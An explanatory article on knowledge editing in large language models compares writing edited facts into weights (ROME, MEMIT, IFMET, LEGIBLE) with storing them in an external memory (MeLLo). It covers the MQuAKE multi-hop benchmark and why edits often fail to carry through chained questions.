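# Storing edited facts outside a language model: retrieval-based updating, the MeLLo method, and the limits of consistency

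## Facts, edits and the two places an update can be stored

Knowledge editing means changing particular facts in a large language model's answers without retraining the whole model. A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions fit an enormous collection of documents. This process also stores facts in the weights. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", such a model will continue with "Seattle", although it contains no table with a row for the Space Needle. A model's trained-in knowledge is what it answers from its weights when the prompt gives no relevant fact.

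A language model's training documents stop at some date. GPT-5's stop in September 2024, when Keir Starmer was British prime minister. Andy Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 as the country's seventh prime minister in a decade (AsiaOne, *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns*, 2026). GPT-5's weights can't reflect that change, so the model needs to get the new name from another source, such as a search result in the prompt.

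Retraining on newer text would fix this, but it is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports that training LLaMA, an early model from Meta, took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors (about a million processor-hours), cost more than $2.4 million and emitted over 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide. A change of prime minister, by comparison, alters one short fact. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) adds that information about changes arrives in small pieces, so the updates a developer has collected at any given time are tiny compared with the original training data.

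### Fact triples and edits

Most research on the problem, including *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). To test whether a model gives this fact, Zhong, Wu and colleagues insert the subject into a sentence template for the relation to get "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", and compare the model's continuation with the object.

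An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. The notation is (s, r, o → o\*), where o is the old object and o\* the new one, as in (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). That edit was current when Zhong and colleagues wrote. Two years earlier, *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used Theresa May → Boris Johnson, and since July 2026 the current edit has been Keir Starmer → Andy Burnham.

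The notation suits facts with one right answer at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) explicitly requires that no two edits in a list give the same subject and relation different objects. This works for a country's head of government, because there is only one, but less well for a relation like "child of".

### The first place: the weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Between layers, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's numbers separately using large weight matrices. Weight editing means changing some of these weights so the model gives the new object for an edited fact.

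The simplest way to update the weights is to fine-tune the model on the new fact alone. Fine-tuning computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to make the new answer, "Rishi Sunak", more probable, and then takes some steps in that direction. Mitchell and colleagues point out that training on a single example tends to overfit, so the model fails to give the new answer when the question is reworded and changes its answers to unrelated questions.

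Their own method, MEND, trains small auxiliary networks that turn the raw gradient into a better weight change. The training favours changes that carry over to rephrased questions and penalises those that disturb the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. This is computationally practical because, for a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, the auxiliary network handles 20,000 inputs instead of 100 million.

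ROME starts by looking for the place where the model retrieves the fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran a model on factual prompts, ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, and then restored single hidden states to see which ones brought the right answer back. Besides the states just before the answer, which one would expect, the important ones lay in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and the feed-forward parts did most of the work there. ROME therefore treats one feed-forward matrix W as a lookup table, in which a key vector k for the subject yields a value vector v carrying facts about it (Wk ≈ v). It inserts the new fact with a rank-one update, a matrix formed by multiplying a column vector by a row vector:

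$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here k\* is the subject's key, and v\* is a value chosen to make the new object probable. C summarises the keys from ordinary Wikipedia text and is used to keep the outputs for other keys close to their original values. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*.

MEMIT extends this to many facts and several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights). ROME makes its one new fact hold exactly, while MEMIT computes the best overall compromise between the new facts and the old ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) sets out this relation formally. After 10,000 simultaneous edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new object for 96.7% of the edited facts and 89.7% of their paraphrases. When the same edits were made one after another with ROME, the figures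 were 21.0% and 19.6%.

### The second place: a store outside the model

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and store the new fact as text outside the model. Zhong and colleagues do this in MeLLo, their method for answering questions from stored edits. A hand-written template turns each edit into a sentence, which is stored in an edited-fact memory that the system searches whenever it receives a question. People can read the stored sentences and correct or delete them. The method also works with models whose weights the user cannot access, such as GPT-3.5. But a stored edit affects an answer only if the system finds it and the model uses it.

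The retriever finds the stored fact that is relevant to a query. Older search methods count shared words, so they work poorly for the query "Who is the UK PM?" and the stored sentence "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is Rishi Sunak", which share only "is" and "the". MeLLo uses Contriever, which Izacard, Caron and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021). Contriever passes a text through a small transformer and averages the hidden states of the last layer, which turns text of any length into one vector of fixed length. It is trained to give a high similarity score to two random excerpts from the same document and a low score to excerpts from different documents, so no human has to label which texts belong together.

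The score is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, the query is (0.9, 0.1). A stored sentence at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and one at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the first ranks higher. Because Contriever encodes queries and stored texts separately, the system computes the stored vectors once, then only has to encode each new query and find the stored vector that scores highest.

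This search always returns the nearest sentence, even when none is relevant. Izacard and colleagues judged Contriever largely by how many relevant documents appeared among the first hundred results, and by that measure it beat the standard word-matching method on 11 of 15 datasets. MeLLo's use of Contriever is much stricter, because it takes only the closest sentence.

The system places the retrieved sentence before the question. A language model's probabilities depend on all the text before the next token, so the sentence makes "Rishi Sunak" far more likely. This is called in-context editing, and it lasts only while the new fact is in the prompt. The weights don't change, so the model can still give the answer it learned in training, even when the prompt contains the new one.

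Text in the prompt can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, tested IKE, a method that puts the new fact and some worked examples into the prompt. On GPT-J and a standard set of factual questions, IKE produced the new answer 99.96% of the time, but only 59% of unrelated answers stayed the same, compared with 99% for ROME. A system that puts edits in the prompt therefore needs a way to leave them out when they are not relevant to the question.

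### What an edited-fact memory is not

Document retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation, uses the same machinery for a different purpose. Its store is a broad collection, perhaps the whole of Wikipedia, meant to contain a passage for nearly every question. Such an index can take up close to 100 gigabytes. An edited-fact memory holds only what has changed. Most questions have no entry in it, and for those the model's trained-in answer still stands.

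One answer may therefore draw on both sources. To answer "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" after the Sunak edit, the system must get the prime minister's name from the memory and his wife's name from the weights. A document retriever might find both names in one article.

"Memory" also has a looser meaning in this literature, and classifications differ. Yao and colleagues put MeLLo under memory-based methods and GRACE, the method of Hartvigsen and colleagues, under added parameters, while He and colleagues count GRACE as memory-based. GRACE attaches a codebook to one layer of the model instead of storing text. Each entry has a key (the hidden state that the wrongly answered question produced on entering that layer), a value (a vector trained to bring out the right answer) and a radius. When a new question's hidden state falls within the radius of its nearest key, the stored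 value replaces the layer's output; otherwise the layer works as usual. A wider radius covers more rewordings of the original question, but also more questions whose answers should not change.

WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies a feed-forward matrix and trains the edits into the copy. For each question, it measures how much the copy's output differs from the original's and uses the copy if the difference exceeds a threshold. Both methods leave the original weights intact, as an edited-fact memory does. But they store edits as numbers specific to one model, which nobody can check by reading.

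### Four demands on an update

Suppose an edit changes the UK prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. Yao and colleagues set out four requirements for the updated system, and most later work has kept the same names for them.

| Demand | Test question | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the system recalls the edited fact | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Rishi Sunak |
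| Generalization: paraphrases work | Who is the UK PM? | Rishi Sunak |
| Locality: unrelated answers stay put | What team does Messi play for? | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability: consequences follow | Who is married to the British Prime Minister? | Akshata Murty |

An edit's scope is the set of questions whose answers it should change. The system should give new answers to those questions and keep its old answers to all others. The first three measures follow from this rule. Reliability is the share of edited questions it answers correctly, generalization is the share of their rewordings it answers correctly, and locality is the share of questions outside the scope whose answers do not change.

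A method can do very well on some of these measures and badly on others. Wang and colleagues used GRACE to make a single edit to LLaMA-2-7B and found reliability of 0.99, perfect locality, and generalization of only 0.36, meaning that the edit corrected the model's answer to the original question but not to most rewordings of it. They were promoting a competing method, which scored 0.92 on the same rewordings, but He and colleagues also found GRACE weak on generalization.

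Locality compares an answer with the model's answer before the edit, regardless of the truth, so a wrong answer passes if it stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues show the opposite failure. After they edited a small model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, it also named him as vice-president. The model's earlier answer about the vice-president was wrong too, so the edit destroyed no correct knowledge, but its effect had plainly spread too far.

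Rewordings are an easy test, so Yao and colleagues added a harder one, portability, which uses aliases for the subject, questions that reverse the relation, and questions that need one further fact. Mitchell and colleagues had already noticed that the datasets of the time did not test what an edit implies. After an edit that makes Boris Johnson prime minister, for example, a model should also answer correctly when asked whether he is a private citizen.

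Portability makes an edit's scope much harder to define. Before Sunak replaces Johnson, "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" and "Who is married to Boris Johnson?" have the same answer. The edit should change only the first answer, because the second doesn't depend on who is Prime Minister. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a question's answer depends on the edited fact.

An external store keeps an edited fact word for word until someone removes it, but the system may still fail to use it correctly when answering. The question about the prime minister's wife is a multi-hop question, one that chains two or more facts. The system has to split it into steps, find the Sunak edit at the first step, get the model to use "Sunak" instead of the "Johnson" it learned in training, and carry "Sunak" into the second step. An error at any point can lead to the outdated answer, Carrie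 Johnson. The system may then name Sunak as prime minister in one answer and Johnson's wife as the prime minister's wife in the next, even though its memory contains no errors. When can a user rely on answers built from stored edits to agree with those edits and with one another?

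## Questions that test an edit's consequences, and how edited weights answer them

The question about the prime minister's wife rests on two facts, (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) and (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson). The object of the first is the subject of the second. Zhong and colleagues call such a sequence a chain of facts:

$$\langle (s_1, r_1, o_1), \ldots, (s_n, r_n, o_n) \rangle, \qquad o_i = s_{i+1}$$

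The multi-hop question built on a chain names only the first subject, $s_1$, and asks for the last object, $o_n$. The model has to find the entities in between, called bridge entities, on its own.

Editing one fact can replace every fact after it in the chain. Once Sunak is prime minister, the second fact becomes (Rishi Sunak, spouse, Akshata Murty), an unedited fact that the model should have from training. Repeating the edited fact is enough only when it comes last in the chain, because its new object is then the answer.

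### Building MQuAKE

Most later work on this problem uses the benchmark MQuAKE (Multi-hop Question Answering for Knowledge Editing). Zhong and colleagues took its facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that stores each fact as a triple of two entities and the relation linking them. They chose 37 common relations, kept the 20% of entities with the most Wikipedia links, and sampled chains of two, three or four facts. They kept the questions natural with a few rules, such as excluding chains that loop back on themselves or use the same relation twice.

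They then asked GPT-J for each fact separately and threw out every chain containing a fact it couldn't recall. So when GPT-J answers one of these questions incorrectly before any edit, the cause isn't a missing fact. For each remaining chain, ChatGPT wrote three phrasings of the question.

The larger part of the benchmark, MQuAKE-CF, uses counterfactual edits, which are deliberately false. For each chain, the researchers picked one or more facts at random, replaced each fact's object with another that suits the relation, and followed the new chain to its end. They kept the result only if the final answer changed. In one example, the creator of the film *WALL-E* changes from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and the University of Glasgow moves to Beijing. The question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar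 is based, to Beijing, because Watt worked for the University of Glasgow.

The full set has 9,218 chains, but most experiments use a subset of 3,000. Zhong and colleagues corrected this subset in September 2024 because some of its edits contradicted each other. Their figures below come from the corrected version, but some later papers still quote the older, slightly different figures.

MQuAKE-T uses real changes instead. The researchers compared copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023, and found that most differences were only in how facts were recorded, such as reclassifying an encyclopedia as a "written work". They therefore hand-picked six relations where a difference probably meant a real change, mainly in who holds an office. This gave 1,868 chains with one edit each, about three quarters of them two hops long.

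Real changes make a more natural test, but the test becomes less useful as models train on newer text that already includes those changes. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 60.8% on MQuAKE-T's two-hop questions before any editing. A recent model's high score on MQuAKE-T may therefore be weak evidence that the editing method works.

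### Three measures and a lenient rule

The benchmark has three measures. Edit-wise success is the share of edits the model recalls when asked directly. Instance-wise accuracy is the share of chains for which it recalls every fact, including the unedited ones, when asked about each separately. Multi-hop accuracy, the main measure, is the share of chains for which it gives the right final answer to at least one of the question's three phrasings.

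That rule is lenient, especially if the aim is consistency. A model that gives the new answer to one phrasing and the old answer to the other two gets full credit. A model that answered each phrasing correctly one time in five, independently of the others, would score 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. In practice the answers aren't independent, so the effect is smaller, but a multi-hop score is still an upper limit on how often a user who words the question one particular way gets the right answer.

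### What the editors of 2023 scored

Zhong and colleagues applied four weight-editing methods to GPT-J, editing the facts in one chain at a time. All figures are percentages, and the first row gives the unedited model's score on the original answers.

| Method | Edits recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop | Multi-hop with written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
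| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

MEMIT stored nearly every edit in the model, but the model correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions that depended on those edits. Similarly, Vicuna-7B, another small model of the time, recalled 99.7% of the edits made with ROME but correctly answered only 6.9% of multi-hop questions.

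In the first row, the unedited GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the questions, even though it could recall each individual fact in the chains. Because it was already poor at chaining facts, a fair target for an editor is that score rather than 100%.

The last column shows results with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples that state each intermediate fact before giving the answer. Once the model has named the bridge entity, the next hop becomes an ordinary question about a named subject. This prompting helped ROME most, and almost entirely on short chains. ROME reached 37.3% on two-hop questions, close to the unedited model's 39.5%, but only 10.0% on three-hop and 7.7% on four-hop questions.

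On the real-world changes in MQuAKE-T, ROME and MEMIT recalled every edit but answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions. MEND answered 16.0%, or 38.2% with written-out reasoning, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND happens to suit relations like head of state. They concluded that these methods were "hard coding" facts into the weights instead of integrating them. MeLLo, their own external-memory method, scored 38.9% on MQuAKE-CF with the same GPT-J.

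### Why a fact written in one place fails to chain

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, looked for the cause inside GPT-J using the logit lens. This method applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from a middle layer, showing which words the model would predict if it stopped there. At the last token of a two-hop prompt, the bridge entity stood out most in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the bridge entity outright, that entity showed no such peak.

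To test whether the bridge entity contributes to the answer or only appears before it, the researchers suppressed it in the hidden state of one layer at a time. Suppressing it in layers 17 to 19 made the right answer less likely, while suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect. When they repeated the experiment on the feed-forward parts alone, the effect appeared in layers 17 to 21.

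GPT-J therefore seems to look up the same fact in different layers depending on the question. For "the capital of Spain", it uses early layers, at the word "Spain". For "the capital of the country where Barcelona is located", it first identifies Spain, which takes until the middle layers, and then looks up the capital in later ones. An editor that replaces "Madrid" with "Hartford" in layers 3 to 8 doesn't change those later layers, so the model still answers "Madrid" to the second question.

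If this is right, edits should fail mainly when the edited fact is the second hop. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET, a close relative of MEMIT that edits early layers (3 to 8). The edited model answered 64.3% of two-hop questions correctly when the edit was the first hop, but only 2.9% when it was the second. Before editing, the model gave the original answers to 50.6% and 41.7% of the same questions, respectively.

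Writing a fact into a later layer helps when the edited fact is the second hop of a question, but hurts when it is the first. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, applied ROME's edit at different layers of GPT-J and tested it on 599 two-hop questions. At layer 5, the model answered 28.3% of questions with an edited first hop and 3.9% of those with an edited second hop. At layer 20, the figures were 3.3% and 10.0%. The model has to complete the first hop before it starts the second lookup, and an edit in too late a layer takes effect after that point. The researchers call this "hopping too late", a phrase from earlier work. An editor can't choose the right layer in advance, because the same fact may be the first hop of one question and the second hop of another.

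Even for second hops, edits at layer 20 reached only 10.0% accuracy, partly because late edits depend heavily on wording. When the researchers asked directly about an edited first-hop fact in new words, accuracy fell from 92.5% for edits at layer 5 to 31.7% at layer 20. Rewording the context changes ROME's key vector for the subject more in later layers. The cosine similarity between the original and reworded keys (1 means they point the same way) fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

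He, Chen and colleagues found another fault, unrelated to lookup order, in which an edited model gives the edited object as the answer to a question that asks for something else. After an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, a model asked which country the tallest building is in may answer "Eiffel Tower". To measure this, they removed the edited object from the model's possible answers and counted how many more questions it answered correctly. For unedited GPT-J, the number of correct answers rose only slightly, from 121 to 125. After a ROME edit at layer 5, it rose from 85 to 121. In those extra cases, the model had ranked the right answer just behind the edited object. The researchers suggest that ROME adds a strong new signal without erasing the old fact, and in 46% of cases the old answer remained among the model's ten most likely tokens.

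### Writing the fact in more than one place

Zhang and colleagues based their method, IFMET, on their diagnosis. It first edits the early layers in the usual way. Then it finds a fact that leads to the edited subject, such as (Barcelona, country, Spain), builds a two-hop prompt from it, and uses that prompt to edit layers 16 to 20 as well. With written-out reasoning, GPT-J then answered 31.0% of MQuAKE-CF questions correctly, compared with 17.0% for PMET alone. The unedited model scored 42.8% on the original answers. IFMET closed more than half of that gap, but the edited model still gave the outdated answer to 21.3% of questions.

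The experiments also support the explanation behind the method. On a smaller test set, without written-out reasoning, IFMET scored 28.4% and PMET 15.9%. Using two-hop prompts on early layers gave 15.1%, and using ordinary prompts on late layers gave 17.7%, so the gain needs both two-hop prompts and late layers. However, locality, the share of neighbouring facts that stayed unchanged, fell from 78.6% to 69.9%. The two-hop prompts use the same relations as the benchmark, but the benefit doesn't depend much on this. When LLaMA-2-7B wrote its own, rougher prompts, the score fell only to 26.9%.

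IFMET adds a hop before the edit, while *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) adds one after it. The method looks up the new object in a knowledge graph and turns its facts into further edits, for example making "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" continue with "Akshata Murty". This raised GPT-J's score from 8.1% with MEMIT to 14.5%. To check whether the method was just writing the test answers into the model, the researchers left out the links that the test asked about. The score was still 11.5%, so about half of the gain came from elsewhere, but the other half required someone to list the consequences beforehand.

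He, Chen and colleagues use redundant editing, inserting the same fact with ROME into several layers at once. With six copies between layers 5 and 20, average accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. The whole gain came from second-hop edits, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. Accuracy on first-hop edits fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

The abstract describes the side effect as "trading off some specificity", which understates it. Specificity, which measures how often the model still ranks the true object above the edited one for similar subjects, fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. If the edit had moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model would now rank Rome above Paris for most other Paris landmarks too. Its text also became far more repetitive. The low specificity makes the 39.8% hard to interpret, because the correct answer after a second-hop edit is the edited object, and a model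 that produces that object in many contexts will get many of these questions right. Redundant editing provides good evidence about where the model retrieves facts, but I wouldn't call it a usable editing method.

### Editing the path instead of the place

Other researchers study which parts of the model carry a fact from one hop to the next. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) have another language model write practice questions that use the new fact in longer chains, then fine-tune on those questions. They hope this practice will activate the right parts of the model without anyone having to identify them.

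Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, do identify them. Their method, MCircKE, treats the model as a network of modules (attention heads and feed-forward parts) joined by connections. It runs the model on a two-hop prompt, such as one asking for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, and again on the same prompt with Lionel Messi as the subject. For each connection $e$, it estimates how much the difference between the two runs matters to the answer:

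$$\text{score}(e) = \Delta_e \cdot \bar{g}_e$$

Here $\Delta_e$ is how much the signal on the connection changes between the prompts, and $\bar{g}_e$ is the sensitivity of the model's loss (a measure of its error) to that signal, averaged over five points on the way from one prompt to the other. MCircKE keeps the few thousand connections with the largest scores, called the circuit, and trains small additions to the weights of the modules in it while everything else stays frozen.

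On GPT-J, MCircKE answered 59.3% of the multi-hop questions, compared with 56.3% for CaKE and 23.2% for ROME. Its lead over CaKE was larger on GPT-2 Large (50.4% against 35.0%) and Qwen2.5-7B (46.2% against 35.4%). The choice of connections also mattered. In a test of 1,000 cases on GPT-2 Large, editing the circuit scored 67.7%, compared with 39.3% for updating the whole model and 15.1% for updating an equally large random set of connections.

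These results are strong, but the method finds the circuit by chaining together the original facts supplied with the test instance, which gives it information about the coming question that someone updating a deployed model wouldn't have. Zhao and colleagues also tested only single edits. They checked for side effects on two general question sets, where scores changed by 0.10 and 0.24 points, but such sets would hardly reveal damage to closely related facts.

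### Two kinds of question in one score

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, points out that multi-hop accuracy mixes two very different tasks. If the edited fact comes last, the answer is the new object, which editing trained the model to output. If it comes first, the model has to use the new object to reach an old fact about it. Of the 300 two-hop test cases Shi used for Qwen2.5-7B, 241 ended in the new object. A method can therefore score well on the benchmark while rarely using a new fact to reach an old one.

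Separating the two tasks also shows that some editors fail at one and others fail at the other. The table below includes AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that restricts its weight changes to protect other facts. The PMET figures come from Zhang and colleagues and the rest from Shi, whose ranges cover three models of 7 to 8 billion weights.

| Editor | Edit comes first, answer is an old fact | Edit comes last, answer is the new object |
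|---|---|---|
| PMET (early layers) | 64% | 3% |
| AlphaEdit (early layers) | 46–53% | 2–12% |
| Fine-tuning (all layers) | 30% | 81–89% |

Early-layer editors attach the fact to a named subject, so the model can retrieve it early enough to use in a second hop. But the model can't retrieve it when the subject is a bridge that the question doesn't name. Fine-tuning trains the model to output the new object, which helps only when that object is the answer. CaKE's practice questions didn't change this. When the edited fact came first, CaKE scored 27% to 34%, about the same as plain fine-tuning.

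Shi traced the fine-tuning failure to the hidden state at the end of the bridge phrase, for example "the country of citizenship of" followed by a person's name. After an edit that makes the person Japanese, this state should resemble the model's state for "Japan", but fine-tuning brought it no closer. When Shi replaced this one state with the model's own state for the new entity, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55% on Qwen2.5-7B, which showed that the model could still do the second hop when given the right bridge entity.

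LEGIBLE, Shi's editing method, trains for this directly. It adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o^*) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o^*) \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the edited model's hidden state at layer $t$ after it processes a description of the bridge, and $e_t(o^*)$ is the original model's state after it processes the new object in a neutral sentence. The penalty shrinks as the two states become more similar. Another term keeps the states for other subjects of the same relation from changing.

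On the questions where the edit comes first, LEGIBLE scored 71% on Qwen2.5-7B, 62% on Llama-3-8B and 63% on Qwen3-8B, without written-out reasoning. The unedited models scored 54%, 51% and 52% on the original versions of these questions. So for a single edit and a two-hop question, weight editing has more than closed the gap that Zhong and colleagues found.

The remaining weakness is locality, which means changing one fact without disturbing others. After a LEGIBLE edit, Qwen2.5-7B kept 66% of its correct answers about other subjects with the same relation, and Llama-3-8B kept only 46%. Changing one person's citizenship can therefore make the model lose about a third to a half of its correct answers about other people's citizenship. AlphaEdit kept 93% to 99% of such answers but was worse at chaining facts.

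Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. CaKE scores 35% on Qwen2.5-7B in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 75% in Shi's, which used only two-hop questions and an instruction-tuned version of the model. The safest comparison is between an edited model and the same model before the edit, within a single paper.

Most of these results also come from editing one chain at a time. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases in successive batches. They edited only the stored vectors that a newer type of model looks up for each short run of tokens in its input. When the model had to answer directly, their method did about as well as fine-tuning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the method was nearly three times as accurate as the best competitor, because each intermediate step added words that made the model look up the updated vectors.

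## MeLLo step by step

MeLLo (Memory-based Editing for Large Language Models) has the model write out every intermediate answer, which had already helped models edited by changing their weights. The model writes one single-hop subquestion at a time. After each one, a program searches the memory of edited facts for one that might change the answer.

### The memory and the prompt

Before answering any questions, the program turns each edit into a sentence using the template for its relation, so (WALL-E, creator, Andrew Stanton → James Watt) becomes "WALL-E was created by James Watt". The sentence leaves out the old object. The program saves the sentence with its Contriever vector. Adding an edit later means encoding one more sentence, and withdrawing one means deleting its entry.

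The model learns to use this memory from its prompt rather than through training. The prompt begins with four worked demonstrations. One asks for the capital of the country of citizenship of Ivanka Trump's spouse, with an invented edit that makes Jared Kushner a citizen of Canada. The first subquestion is who her spouse is. The retrieved sentence is about Kushner's citizenship, which is irrelevant here, so the answer stays "Jared Kushner". The next subquestion is what Kushner's citizenship is. Retrieval returns the same sentence, and this time the answer changes from "United States" to "Canada". The final answer is Ottawa. The demonstration gives the model a fixed layout to copy and shows it when to use a retrieved edit and when to ignore one.

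### The loop

After the demonstrations comes the user's question, and then the following steps repeat:

1. The model writes a subquestion.
2. The model writes a tentative answer from its trained-in knowledge.
3. The program uses the subquestion as a query and retrieves the single closest edit.
4. The model does the self-check, judging whether the retrieved edit contradicts the tentative answer.
5. If it does, the model takes the answer from the edit. Otherwise it keeps its own.
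6. The model writes the next subquestion, or the final answer if no hops remain.

The program lets the model generate text until a retrieved fact should appear, then stops it, inserts the fact and has it continue. This way, the program doesn't need a separate model call for each step.

```
# Whenever the edits change
for each edit (s, r, o → o*):
    sentence = fill the template for r with s and o*     # program
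    save sentence and Contriever(sentence)               # program

# For each question
text = four demonstrations + question                    # program
repeat, up to a maximum number of rounds:
    new = continue text until a retrieved fact is due    # model
    text = text + new                                    # program
    if new contains a final answer: return it            # program
    q = the newest subquestion in new                    # program
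    fact = the saved sentence closest to q               # retriever
    text = text + "Retrieved fact: " + fact              # program
```

In the first round, `new` holds a subquestion and a tentative answer. In every later round, it holds the self-check on the fact just pasted in, the resulting answer for that hop, and then either the next subquestion with its tentative answer or the final answer.

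MeLLo searches for edits using only the subquestion, not the tentative answer. The model keeps the tentative answer for that hop if no edit applies, and compares the edit with it if one does.

The self-check tests both relevance and agreement by judging whether the retrieved edit contradicts the model's answer. The model keeps its answer if the edit is about something else, or if the edit agrees with the answer, as happens when a newer model has learned the change in training. The edit should replace the answer only if it has the same subject and relation but a different object.

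The model makes all the judgements in this procedure. The program only retrieves facts and pastes them into the prompt. It has no rule that makes a stored edit override the model's answer, and it doesn't verify the model's self-check. If the model writes that "James Watt" doesn't contradict "Andrew Stanton", the program continues with Stanton, so the answer to even a single hop can be wrong when the memory is correct.

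### The WALL-E question, hop by hop

The WALL-E question from MQuAKE-CF asks in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. With only its two edits in memory, (WALL-E, creator, Andrew Stanton → James Watt) and (University of Glasgow, headquarters, Glasgow → Beijing), a successful run goes like this:

| Subquestion (model) | Tentative answer (model) | Closest stored edit (retriever) | Self-check (model) | Answer to this hop |
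|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who created WALL-E? | Andrew Stanton | WALL-E was created by James Watt | Contradiction | James Watt |
| Who is James Watt's employer? | University of Glasgow | WALL-E was created by James Watt | No contradiction | University of Glasgow |
| In which city is the University of Glasgow's headquarters? | Glasgow | The headquarters of University of Glasgow is located in the city of Beijing | Contradiction | Beijing |

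The model then writes "Beijing" as its final answer.

The memory contains nothing about Watt's employer. That fact is true and needed no edit, so the model has to supply it from its weights. The retriever still returns a sentence. In the table, it is assumed to return the WALL-E sentence, which names Watt, but it could also return the one about the University of Glasgow. Neither sentence states who employed Watt, so the self-check has to reject either one.

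This hop can go wrong even though both stored edits are correct. Watt made instruments for the University of Glasgow as a young man, but he is much better known for the steam-engine business he later ran near Birmingham with Matthew Boulton. A model could defensibly answer "Boulton and Watt", but the next subquestion would then be about a firm for which the memory has no edit, and the final answer would probably be Birmingham.

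The self-check can also fail. Suppose the retriever returns the headquarters sentence and the model wrongly accepts it, writing "Beijing" as the answer to a question about Watt's employer. If the model stops there and gives "Beijing" as its final answer, the benchmark's main measure counts this as a success.

### What a question costs

The WALL-E question takes three retrievals and four model calls. An n-hop question takes n retrievals and n + 1 calls, because in every call after the first, the model both judges the last retrieved edit and writes what comes next. An implementation that requests the subquestion, the tentative answer and the self-check separately needs about 3n + 1 calls.

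A weight-edited model can answer in one call. Adding an edit with MeLLo takes almost no computation, but answering a question takes more, even when no edit affects it, because the program has to search before it can determine whether an edit applies. The prompt also grows with each step, and every call has to process the four demonstrations and everything written so far, unless the system saves its earlier computations.

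Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured MeLLo's running time and token use in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, which compares it with three later methods. With LLaMA-3-8B, MeLLo took 7.2 seconds per test case on questions averaging 2.7 hops and 8.5 seconds on four-hop questions. It processed 756 input tokens per inference. If an inference is one model call, a question of average length needs about 3.7 calls and 2,800 input tokens. MeLLo also wrote 172 tokens per case, while the other three methods wrote 84 to 108. Its tentative answers and written-out self-checks probably account for much of the difference.

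Seven seconds is slow for a chat assistant but tolerable for many other uses, and two of the later methods took at least twice as long.

### What the method's inventors claim for it

Zhong and colleagues give three practical arguments for MeLLo. It needs no training and no access to the model's weights. It leaves the model unchanged, so an edit can't damage unrelated abilities the way a weight change can. And because the edits are kept in a list, an operator can add or remove them at any time.

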